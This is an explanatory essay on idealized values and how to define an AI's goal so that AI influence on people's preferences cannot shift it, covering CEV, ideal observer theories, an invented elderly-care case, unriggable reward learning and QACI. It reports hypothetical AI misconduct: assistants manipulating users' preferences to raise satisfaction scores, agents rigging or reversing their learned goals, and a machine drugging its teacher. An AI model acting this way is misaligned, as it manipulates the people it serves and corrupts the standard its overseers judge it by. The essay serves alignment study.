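# Idealized values and the AI-shaped evidence about them

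## Idealized values and why AI influence makes people turn to them

Idealized values are what a person or group would value after a specified process of improvement, such as learning the relevant facts, reflecting for longer, or shedding a bias they regret. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what to want. AI researchers adopted it because they needed a way to say what a very capable machine should aim at without listing every good thing. The idea now has a further use, because AI systems talk with large numbers of people and can change what those people want. Judging whether such a change is acceptable requires a standard that the change has not already influenced, and what people would value on reflection looks like a good candidate.

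Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes look mistaken by their own standards. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens, and if Alfred knew this he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. In another, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't.

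Alfred is missing a fact, and once he learned it, his existing concern for conscious animals would be enough to correct his mistake. Harriet may already have all her facts right. To say that her idealized self would drop the desire, one has to side with her wish against her craving, and no amount of information about the co-worker settles which side to take. Carlsmith notes that Alfred's is basically the only one of the eight cases that is a plain mistake about means. The process of improvement therefore has to do more than correct beliefs, and philosophers disagree a good deal about what else it should include.

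Three letters keep the parts separate. S is the *starting state*: the person or population, at a given date, to whom the improvement applies. P is the *idealization procedure*, the specified process itself. V is the result, the idealized values:

V = P(S)

For Alfred, S is Alfred today, P includes telling him what Doggo is, and V no longer contains his concern for Doggo's happiness. For Harriet, P has to include something like removing the desires she would rather not have. In nearly every case that matters, nobody has run P, so V is a hypothetical fact about S, and we can't learn it by watching Alfred play with Doggo in the park.

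Carlsmith questions an ambitious view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that a thing is valuable, relative to you, *because* you would value it after idealization. This had been his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that idealized values could supply a privileged and authoritative standard. One can use V without accepting this view. When V serves only as the standard for judging whether AI's influence on present values is acceptable, it is an *idealized baseline*, and it mainly has to be a better standard for judging that influence than the influenced preferences are.

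### From the ideal observer to extrapolated volition

The philosopher Kawall notes that readers have treated both David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, and he calls Roderick Firth's 1952 paper perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the theory. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that to apply an ethical term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and perceives everything, and Firth accepted that any plausible description of it would be a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that nobody has any obvious access to the reactions of such a being. Following Smith, he builds the observer out of the ways people in a society actually judge one another, then widens it until it can judge that society's own norms. This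 observer is easier to consult, but it is tied, at least at first, to the shared experience of one society, which is a drawback if machines have supplied part of that experience.

Firth's formula uses hardly anything about the particular person, S. Richard Brandt started close to Firth with his "Qualified Attitude Method" (1959), a test of whether moral judgments are correct. By 1979 he had turned to people's own desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information, a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy".

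Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986, reprinted in Railton's 2003 *Facts, Values, and Norms*) also starts from a particular person. Railton argues that actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for a person because they often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He therefore imagines that a person, A, has an improved counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons flawlessly about means. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself back in A's position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he wants Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus is advising Lonnie, so he need not be thirsty himself.

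David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) identifies values with exactly those things that we would tend to value if our conditions were ideal. This raises the question of whether different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. Lewis denied that his theory implies that they would, but added that "it comes too close for comfort".

In the symposium that Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) published as *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith discussed Philippa Foot's example of the citizens of Leningrad who defended their city through the siege. If asked why they love Leningrad and not Berlin, they can only answer that they grew up there. That explains their love without justifying it, and nobody minds. Smith thought that people would mind, and rightly panic, if they could explain their concern for justice only by when, where and how they were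 brought up. He later argued that whether an act is morally right depends on whether our fully rational selves would want us to do it. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denied that reasons for action match what we would desire if fully rational. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks his earlier book gave the wrong answer about what opens our basic desires to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency.

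The founding text in AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a superintelligent machine should try to bring about. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would honour his decision but go against what Yudkowsky calls his volition. To find a volition in harder cases, the machine takes in Fred's brain-state or a model of his mind (S), applies a process that Yudkowsky calls the *dynamic* (P), and outputs an estimate of what Fred would want (V). The estimate can be bad. Yudkowsky jokes that a process could be called volition-extrapolating even if it only pictured Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves.

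The full proposal applies to humankind. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would wish for under several changes at once:

- People know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster, a phrase that Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better.
- They are more the people they wish they were. A Fred who hates Steve, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill, would on this count repudiate his wish to kill Steve.
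- They have grown up farther together, since a person who decides everything alone in a padded cell is a bad model of anyone.

The machine acts only where the results converge and different people's wishes cohere. People's wishes about how the extrapolation should go also constrain it. Yudkowsky also wanted to track how unpredictable an extrapolation is ("spread"), how self-contradictory it is ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). As these increase, the case for acting on V should weaken much faster than the case for holding back. If spread and muddle grow too high, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

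He also warned that a helpful human friend should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

Nick Bostrom calls the wider strategy indirect normativity and discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Pablo describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance in terms of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

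### Why present preferences fail once AI can change them

Most of the writers above wanted idealization to correct ignorance and confusion, but influence is a different problem. Railton anticipated it in general terms when he wrote that the cultural mechanisms that help people learn what is good for them also create a vast potential for instilling wants that conflict with their interests. AI may also be the source of the wants that people use to assess it.

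In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tell the story of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does. So it soothes her and goes along with her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

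In their other example, a system can at each step either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the policy with the highest total over any run of more than two steps is to convert him and keep exposing him. The total doesn't distinguish between preferences Bob already had and preferences the system produced in him, so a system can score perfectly by satisfying the ones it produced.

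An obvious reply is to go by the old preferences, the ones Bob and Alice had before the machine got to them. Carroll and colleagues have a case against that too. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose makers fixed its idea of a good answer by what Charlie approved of at the outset. If Charlie at that time endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them for as long as he uses it, even if he was bound to question them later. The old preferences are free of the machine's influence but keep all of Charlie's mistakes. (The formal version of these cases, in which the same authors compare eight possible goals for an AI and find fault with each, is a subject of its own.)

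The complaint also can't be simply that somebody influenced Alice. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people construct their preferences as they interact with one another and with their tools. Even the wording of a question can shape preferences. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when its description gives survival rates than when it gives the equivalent death rates. Schools shape children's values on purpose, and few people object. If people never had a set of preferences free of influence, "the AI changed them" is not by itself a criticism. We also need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among the things they want from the way a person's values develop.

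A counterfactual standard seems to fill this gap. It takes S from before the influence, so the machine has contributed nothing to it, and applies a P that corrects mistakes, so Charlie's are not preserved. It then compares the result with what people want now. If Alice would have come around to relaxed eating anyway, given full information and time, the assistant only sped up the change. If she wouldn't have, it talked her out of something she had reason to keep.

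Even researchers who like the general idea call it partial. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that aiming at informed preferences avoids the harder question of what to do when those preferences change through drift, choice or personal transformation. In the notation, someone still has to pick the date of S. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this better than relying on people's immediate reactions, but it requires a way of asking that people's existing convictions don't distort. This objection concerns how to find out what the standard is, not the standard itself.

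### Who should care for the old

In an invented example, a country must decide how much of the care for its elderly machines should do. The options lie on a scale from 0, where machines do all the care work, to 100, where human carers do all of it. The citizens' idealized preference for human carers, V, is some point on this scale. The government has agreed to train and hire many human carers if V is above 50, and to buy machines if it is below.

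Nearly everyone in the country has used AI assistants for years, and the assistants have spoken well of machine care. When someone asks about an ageing parent, the assistant mentions that machines don't lose patience or call in sick. It may say this because it is true and relevant, or because its training happened to reward the remark. In surveys, the average preference for human carers has fallen from 70 before the assistants came into wide use to 40 today.

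Suppose the country's actual mix of care has stayed at 40 throughout. If we judge the service by how closely what people get matches what they want, it used to be off by 30 points and is now perfect, even though it has hired no new carers.

The fall from 70 to 40 has at least two explanations. The citizens in the earlier surveys had barely seen a care machine, and they may have learned something since, in which case V could well lie near 40 and the assistants taught them well. Or the assistants may have worn down a preference that would have survived any amount of information and reflection, in which case V is still near 70. The citizens would then be in the position that worried Smith, able to explain where their view of machine care came from but not to justify it. The survey results fit both explanations, but the government's decision depends on which is true.

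Railton thought that experience often corrects people's wants. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie is ill and drinks lukewarm 7-Up by chance. He feels better, and over several trips he develops a taste for clear liquids at such times. But Railton expected this process to be less reliable when the link between a want and its results is more indirect. A 40-year-old voter who favours having machines care for the elderly will wait decades to find out what receiving that care is like. Until then, most of what she knows about it will be what she has been told, often by AI assistants or people who use them.

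Now let S be the citizens as they were before the assistants spread, and let P give them full information and time to think, with no assistant taking part. Nothing an assistant has said since then enters S or P, so if V has a definite value, the assistants have not changed it. But nobody can run P on the citizens of years ago. To estimate V, the government has to survey people who are alive now, or consult records and experts. The people it surveys have spent years talking to the assistants, and so have many of those who write the records and advise on what they mean. The assistants may therefore have changed the results of every survey the government could use to estimate V, without changing V itself.

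## What it means for idealized values to be independent of actual history

In the elderly-care example, the assistants leave V unchanged only because S dates from before they spread and P excludes them. If S dated from after they spread, or if P included them, V might change too.

To check a definition of V, compare two histories of the country that are identical until the day the assistants arrive. In the *silent history* the assistants help people with everything else but never mention care for the elderly. In the *talking history* they speak well of machine care, as in the original story. Each history has its own citizens and its own government, and both governments use the same definition of V, worded the same way. Write S_h and P_h for the starting state and the procedure that this definition picks out in history h:

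V_h = P_h(S_h)

V is *metaphysically independent* of the assistants' influence if V_silent = V_talking, and if the same holds for any other pair of histories that differ only in how AI influenced people. This definition doesn't depend on whether either government could ever find out what V is.

The two histories must differ only in how AI influenced people, so the care machines have to be equally good in both. If AI had also improved the machines in the talking history, fully informed citizens might want fewer human carers there just because the machines were better, which wouldn't show that the assistants had changed anyone's values. Indirect effects do count as influence, as when a woman who never uses an assistant hears from her brother what his assistant told him.

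A thermometer on a garden wall illustrates what V has to be like to pass. The sun heats the thermometer's metal casing, so it reads 31 degrees when the air is at 26. The casing affects the reading but not the air temperature, and a better casing would remove the error. But if the gardener wants to know how hot it gets *inside the casing*, where she plans to keep seeds, swapping the casing changes the temperature she is asking about, and even a perfect thermometer will show a different number. Philosophers would say that the reading of the air temperature depends on the casing only *causally*, whereas the casing is *constitutive* of the seed question, because it is part of what the question is about.

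The assistants affect survey answers, but they affect V only if its definition refers to something they have changed. Ben-Moshe makes a related distinction between responses that constitute a moral standard and responses that are only evidence of it. *On the limits of idealized values* illustrates this distinction with Clippy, an imaginary robot that makes paperclips because its programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design. Clippy's behaviour is evidence of its values, but the slot determines them. If people had such slots, an assistant could change everything a citizen says about care without changing her values. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and concerns from which the idealization procedure has to produce values. Years of conversation with an assistant about care can become part of that tangle.

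### Which people the process starts from

Suppose that P, applied to the citizens as they were before the assistants, gives an idealized preference for human carers of 60. (Their surveys stood at 70, but some of them warm to the machines once they have the full facts.) In the silent history nothing else changes their views, so P also gives 60 for the present citizens. In the talking history the present citizens start at 40. Full information corrects a few exaggerations and raises the figure to 45, but they still like machine care. The government's threshold is 50, so in the talking history the result is above the threshold if P starts from the earlier citizens and below it if P starts from the present ones.

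The most natural definition makes V what *we*, the people asking, would value if we knew more and thought longer. Lewis's theory of value also refers to what "we" would value, and he listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions it raises. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, distinguishes two readings of the word. On the *flexible* reading, "we" means us as we would be in whatever situation is under discussion. On the *rigid* reading, it means "we, as we actually are", even in discussions of situations where we would have been different.

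*Rigidification* turns a flexible description into a rigid one, often by adding the word "actually". If the tallest person in a room had stayed at home, somebody else would have been the tallest person in the room, but the person who is *actually* the tallest in the room would have been at home. *Two notions of necessity* (Davies and Humberstone, 1980) studies the logic of this word.

López de Sa thinks that value words are flexible. He asks whether *The Simpsons*, which is funny, would still have been funny if our sense of humour had been so different that it amused nobody, and he expects most people to say no. He then applies the same test to "good". Given his actual attitudes, he would on reflection value a lie that a man called Santi told him. If he had been stricter about lying, he wouldn't have valued it, and his intuition is that the lie would then not have been good. He admits that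 people quite often claim not to share this intuition.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a case that favors rigid accounts, which judge every place and time by one fixed set of responses. Suppose something in the atmosphere changed people's characters so that they came to approve of torture for fun. A flexible account, which takes the people of each time and place as they are, would make torture permissible there, and Vallentyne calls this crazy. He wants to say that those people are depraved and that their approval is irrelevant, and a rigid account allows him to say it. Vallentyne lists Lewis among the defenders of rigid accounts, while López de Sa credits Lewis with most of the flexible account.

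An assistant that praises machine care to millions of people is a bit like Vallentyne's atmosphere. But whether his verdict applies here depends on whether a preference for human carers is more like a sense of humour or an objection to torture, and people could reasonably disagree about that. Someone who considers it a matter of taste may think that the citizens of the talking history have a different taste and should get the care they like.

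Someone who wants a standard that the assistants can't move won't get one by rigidifying on "we, as we actually are". The citizens of the talking history can say those words too, and when they do, they fix the standard to themselves. The table gives V under three definitions. Each column heading names the speaker's own history first, then the history she is judging.

| V is what these people would value after P | Silent, judging silent | Silent, judging talking | Talking, judging silent | Talking, judging talking |
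| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The present citizens of the history being judged | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| We, as we actually are now | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| The citizens on a named date before the assistants | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Only the two outer columns matter for independence, because in them each government applies the definition to its own history. "We, as we actually are now" gives 60 in one and 45 in the other, just as the flexible definition does. Rigidifying changes only how citizens of one history judge the other. In the talking history, they now believe that 45 would have been right even if the assistants had kept quiet, which if anything makes the assistants' influence harder to criticize.

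Vallentyne describes the same feature in general terms. If an account takes the standard from the speaker's own society, moral words work like "here" and "now", so "Abortion is wrong" may express a different proposition when people assert it in another world or at another time. He mentions that an account can avoid this by giving one occasion of use a special status, much as parents name a child once and everyone keeps using the name. The last row of the table gives a date this status. Both histories contain the same citizens on that date, so S_silent = S_talking, and if P is also the same, V must be the same.

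The definition should give a calendar date. "The citizens just before the assistants began to praise machine care" refers to nobody in the silent history, where the assistants never began to praise it. The date also has to come before all the influence that the standard is meant to judge, which may include recommendation systems that were shaping tastes long before anyone had an assistant. AI researchers Paul Christiano and Tamsin Leake have proposed formal definitions of a machine's goal that try to fix this kind of reference point correctly. Surveys and letters that survive from the date are evidence about S, not S itself.

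Dating S has a drawback, because in Vallentyne's view a rigid account of wrongness is no longer really about people's responses. He compares it to using "the clear stuff that flows in rivers" to pick out H2O. Once we have picked it out, water would still be H2O in a world where something else flowed in the rivers. In the same way, the citizens on the chosen date pick out the number 60, and V stays at 60 whatever happens to them afterwards. So the definition excludes the assistants' influence, but also everything else that has happened to the citizens since, including a public debate about care or the experience of nursing a dying parent. P can supply the facts they would have learned from these events, but unless somebody writes it into P, it can't make them people who have lived through the events.

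López de Sa would add that something can then be good without appealing to the people for whom it is supposed to be good. He wants it to be a necessary truth that if a thing is good, we would desire it under the right conditions of reflection, weakness of will aside. The dated definition breaks this link in the talking history. Its present citizens could learn every fact and think for as long as they liked, and they would still settle at 45, while their government hired carers based on an earlier population's 60. Many people like idealized values because they are linked to what actually moves people, so they may find this unacceptable. Others will say that a standard for judging an influence must be able to differ from the views of the people who underwent it. The second view seems more plausible when V serves only as a baseline for judging the assistants than when it also determines what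 care people get.

### Whether AI takes part in the process, and who chooses it

Fixing the starting state S doesn't make V independent of actual history if P relies on the assistants that history produced. Suppose P gives the citizens of the chosen date a year to think with help from "the best assistant available". In the silent history that assistant says nothing about care, and in the talking history it praises the machines. V may therefore differ between the two histories even though S is the same.

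P could instead name one particular program, with the same code in both histories. V would then be independent of the assistants' actual influence, however slanted the program was. This doesn't count in the program's favour, because independence means only that AI's actual influence hasn't changed the standard, which can still be a bad one. Yudkowsky's potted plant is independent too, since its leaves would wave the same way in either history.

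AI can also affect P by influencing the people who decide what P should be. *On the limits of idealized values* considers three ways to specify an idealization procedure:

- without referring to the person's own attitudes at all
- by appeal to the attitudes the person actually has
- by appeal to the attitudes the person would have after idealization

If P is whatever process the present citizens trust, P_h varies with the history, and V may vary too. If P is the process they would trust after idealization, we first have to specify the idealization, and we face the same choice again. Only a procedure specified without reference to anyone's attitudes is certain to be the same in both histories. Carlsmith's most compelling candidate for such a procedure is giving the citizens full information.

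Even then, someone has to choose which experiences the idealization procedure includes. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him must decide whether his procedure includes reading it. Before reading it he might call the book brainwashing, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a better way to live. In the care example, the equivalent of the novel might be a month in a home run by machines. Citizens of the talking history, who have heard good things about such homes, may think that people have to try machine care to be fully informed about it. Citizens of the silent history may worry that a month of perfectly patient attention would win over anybody, whether or not it was good for them.

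Suppose each government writes its own citizens' answer into P as an explicit rule, with no mention of who favoured it. "V with the month" and "V without the month" are then two different quantities. Each is the same in both histories so, strictly speaking, each passes the test of independence. But the assistants have changed which quantity people call V. A government that adopts one quantity because its citizens have spent years with the assistants has still let the assistants influence its decision.

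Coherent extrapolated volition builds this kind of dependence into P on purpose, by letting people's wishes constrain the extrapolation. Ben-Moshe's observer also has this dependence, because it starts from one society's shared experience. But if the observer overcomes all of that society's biases, its starting point doesn't matter.

### Whether all fully rational people would agree

V_silent and V_talking can be equal even if S differs, provided that P gives the same result for both populations. Michael Smith has defended the strongest version of this idea, that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If he is right, and P makes people fully rational, V doesn't depend on S at all, so neither what the assistants said to the citizens nor the century in which the citizens were born could affect it.

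It's understandable to want idealized values to be independent of actual history. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, recalls that in the 1930s the emotivists took basic moral judgments to express desires that no argument could show to be mistaken. This view came to seem incredible after the war, when people learned the scale of the Nazi atrocities and of the propaganda behind them, because it implied that the Allies and the Nazis differed only in their basic desires. But the wish for a stronger verdict against the Nazis is not evidence that ideal reasoning would have changed their minds.

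The view that Smith opposes goes back to Hume, and Bernard Williams gave its best-known modern version. Williams held that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if their wants were free of faults. He counted only, roughly, mistaken or unjustified beliefs and a failure to fit means to ends as faults. On this view, *intrinsic* desires, the ones that don't rest on any belief about what leads to what, are neither rational nor irrational. Correcting a person's mistakes therefore leaves her intrinsic desires as they were, so if the assistants have given her a new one, it passes unchanged through P into V.

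Smith argues that this view contradicts itself. An agent is someone with the capacities to know what the world is like and to realize her desires in it. An ideal agent has both capacities to the full and exercises them *robustly*, meaning that she would still do well if things had been slightly less ideal. If she does well today only because she happened not to want to deceive herself yesterday, her success is fragile, because a small difference in yesterday's desires would have ruined it. Smith argues that to be robust, she needs an intrinsic desire to have these capacities and another not to interfere with their use. She is just as vulnerable to other people, who might deceive or obstruct her, so they need the same desires, and everyone's desires must cover everyone's capacities. The Humean is then committed to saying both that ideal agents can have any intrinsic desires and that they must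 have certain ones.

A Humean could object to the step from robustness to desires. Smith calls the pair of desires "the most straightforward feature" that would explain why the agent doesn't sabotage herself, which leaves room for other explanations. It also isn't obvious that fragile success makes an agent less rational rather than just less safe.

Even if Smith's argument works, the desires it gives everybody are quite general. An old man who can no longer dress himself or follow the news needs help to keep his capacities, but a machine might help him as well as a nurse would. The two desires therefore don't determine how many carers to hire, and nothing in them favours 60 over 45. They do give a reason to condemn misleading assistants in any history, because an assistant that misled people about machine care would have interfered with their capacity to know things.

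Earlier attempts to show that reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions haven't gone well. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought that people who vividly imagined being each person affected by an action would tend to end up as utilitarians. He admitted that some would not, and called them fanatics or amoralists. He later argued that the fanatics must be failing to imagine properly or contradicting themselves, but according to Smith few philosophers agreed. John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together, doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two people can agree completely about what coherence requires and still finish with different principles because they began confident of different things. Citizens of the silent history may begin convinced that a dying person should have a human hand to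 hold, and citizens of the talking history that nobody should have to depend on a tired stranger, and both groups can make the rest of their views fit.

*On the limits of idealized values* goes further and holds that we can plausibly imagine an ideally coherent agent that aims to maximize suffering and makes no mistake by its own standards. Not everyone will grant that such an agent is possible, but the care example requires only two populations of decent, well-informed people who want somewhat different things for their parents.

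Agreement could also be partial. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson, who pointed out that ideal observers might share attitudes on some moral issues and not on others. In Ben-Moshe's own theory, the observer that is no longer tied to any society forbids slavery and genocide everywhere, but allows some virtues to differ between societies. Adam Smith, for example, thought that manners Russians admired would have been considered barbarous at the French court. If elderly care is similar, idealized citizens of both histories would condemn leaving old people in dirty beds. But the government already knows that, and the two groups may still disagree about the choice it faces between nurses and machines.

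V can stay the same despite the assistants' influence with much less agreement than Smith hoped for, because P has to undo only the difference the assistants made. If they only spread a false belief, such as that care machines never drop anyone, full information removes it, and the present citizens of the talking history still end up at 60. Carlsmith's Alfred, with his robot puppy, is in this position. But if years of pleasant conversation have made people fond of machines, as children grow fond of the town they live in, there may be no false belief to correct. One could add a step to P that removes any fondness due to AI, but P would then have to work out what the citizens would have been like without the assistants. That means rebuilding the earlier population, which a dated definition starts from anyway.

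The most natural definition of idealized values, what those of us alive now would want on reflection, is therefore independent of AI's influence only if P happens to erase AI's effects on us. There is little reason to expect that for attachments and tastes. To ensure independence, a definition must name a starting population from before AI's influence and specify a procedure that is the same whatever AI has done since.

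## Defining an AI's goal so that its influence cannot change it

Suppose the government in the care example tells a planning system to provide whatever mix of care the citizens turn out to want. Machine care is the cheapest to provide, so persuading the citizens to want machines becomes one of the best ways to meet this goal. AI researchers have tried to write goals that give a system no reason to change what people want, mostly by defining the goal in terms of something the system can't influence, such as a fact about the past or the result of an imaginary calculation. Such a goal can fix V exactly, but the system still has to find out what V is.

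### Learning a goal without steering it

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when certain machines that learn their values as they run will try to steer what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that won't. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined exactly what a learning process needs to prevent such steering. In their setting, a *reward function* is a rule that scores everything that happens while the machine runs, and the machine has to learn which one is right as it runs.

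The running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides which career becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child scores 10 with that goal and 1 with medicine.

If the parents always agree on the child's career, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child picks the career by picking the parent. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But that choice still decides the career whenever the parents would give different answers.

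To state the difference exactly, let h be the history of everything the machine does and observes, π its policy for choosing actions, μ the environment (here, what each parent would say), and R a reward function. A learning process gives P(R | h), the probability that R is the right goal after history h. It is *unriggable* if the machine's average final goal,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point the machine has already reached. It is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule P(R | μ), linking environments directly to reward functions, such that

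P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines which goal is right, and the history only supplies evidence about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the parents who answer independently show that the reverse is false. Suppose that in one environment the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and let x be the probability that banking is the right goal there. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, while still thinking it equally likely that the father would agree or disagree. That certainty is correct only if banking is the right goal in both cases, so x = 1. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, and the same reasoning gives x = 0. Since x can't be both, no rule that sets the probability of each goal from the environment alone can match what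 the child concludes.

An unriggable process may still let a machine reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a machine about to play chess. A coin flip decides which colour it plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the goal but not the colour, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the machine is more likely to achieve its goal if it makes the swap.

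Riggable processes produce stranger behaviour. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. If it asked neither, its goal would stay half banking and half medicine, so it went for the banker's money without asking. It expected 4.9 points under that mixed goal, but it scored −0.1 under the goal its mother would have named, when it could have scored 0.9. The equivalent in the care example would be a planning system that never commissions a survey because it expects the answer to be 60.

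The paper illustrates its remedy with an envelope. "Maximize the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is an uninfluenceable goal. If the reward will instead be written an hour from now, the machine can write its own. The goal becomes uninfluenceable again if it refers to what people would have written an hour from now had they never switched the machine on. The machine can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there. The same method works for any learning process. The designers choose a default way for the machine to behave and define the right goal as whatever the process would have settled on if the machine had behaved that way.

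The planning system's envelope could hold the survey results the citizens would have given this year if nobody had ever launched an assistant. If the system persuades a thousand people to like machines, a correct calculation gives their new answers no weight. The calculation also has to allow for what all the other assistants have said to the citizens over the years, which requires knowing how large their effect was. In the definition, this knowledge is represented by P(μ | h), which depends on the probabilities the system assigned to possible environments before it saw any evidence. The child had four environments to consider, but the planning system would have to consider every way in which years of conversation might have changed a country.

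Armstrong and colleagues accept that people would have to settle a lot in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A goal that the AI cannot influence can still be terrible. A commenter on the paper imagined a machine whose fixed goal is for its human teacher to smile, which gives it a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

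### A person in a simulated room

The machine could also take its goal from an envelope that nobody ever fills in. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a goal of this kind. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but as far as he knew it was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences". In outline, the definition has three steps:

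1. Take detailed recordings of a particular person's brain, and define the person mathematically as the simplest model that fits the recordings.
2. Place this model in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where the person can build pleasant surroundings, bring in copies of themselves or other people, and think for as long as they need.
3. Define the AI's utility as whatever this process finally outputs.

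S is the person at the moment of recording, P is the simulated environment, and nothing that happens afterwards affects either. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define, very hard to compute, and impossible for an assistant to change.

The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, but it has to form beliefs about how the simulation would turn out. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a critic shows that a definition can determine V without making this possible. Suppose the designers give the AI a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings instead of the recordings themselves. The hash is a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The definition now begins by trying every possible recording until one matches the code. V is unchanged, but the AI can no longer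 work out from the definition alone even that the person would disapprove of torture.

A hopeful answer in the same discussion is that the AI could learn about its goal by watching or asking people. People can tell that the person in the simulation would probably condemn torture, so an equally clever AI should be able to tell too. This sounds right for torture, but it is less clear for the difference between 45 and 60 on the care scale, because the people the AI watches and asks may be the same people the assistants have been talking to.

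Critics also doubted that the three steps describe the right person or the right kind of reflection. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that the simplest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might describe the entire universe, which would reveal nothing about that person in particular. The definition may also go wrong if a far more powerful agent is simulating the person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be wrong. Another participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* said that someone who spent a century in a box working on a moral question might go mad, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the environment would be much nicer than a box. But he admitted that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and that such a discovery would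 change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

The post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the hard part to simulated people without explaining how they should do it. The post favors finding the procedure humans use to make decisions and improving that procedure by its own criteria. All of these are reasons to doubt that V is a good standard, but none of them gives an assistant a way to change V after the recording.

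### A question put to the past

Leake and Persson's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) uses a stretch of real history instead of Christiano's simulated room. For example, a researcher called Ines might have a file of random data on her laptop. The definition picks out that file, replaces its contents with a question in a counterfactual version of the world, and follows that version forward until Ines writes a reply.

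The formula has to locate the laptop without anyone specifying where it is. In each possible universe, it searches for pairs of computer programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file's contents and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with different contents in the file. The formula gives more weight to simple, fast programs and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. It picks the moment that fits best in time from those at which the programs work, partly so that an adversary can't capture the formula by planting another copy of the file elsewhere.

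Once the question is in place, the formula searches the futures of the altered world for an answer that carries the right signature. The signature is a code computed from the question and the answer together, so that other text doesn't count as an answer. Leake and Persson provisionally make it 2^31 bits long, or about 270 megabytes. The opening question could be something like "return a good scoring of actions", and the formula treats Ines's reply as mathematics that scores each action the AI could take. Ines has only a short time, but she doesn't need to finish the job. Her reply can use the formula to put a new question to another version of the same Tuesday, and that version of her can do the same, so many short reflections can add up to a very long one.

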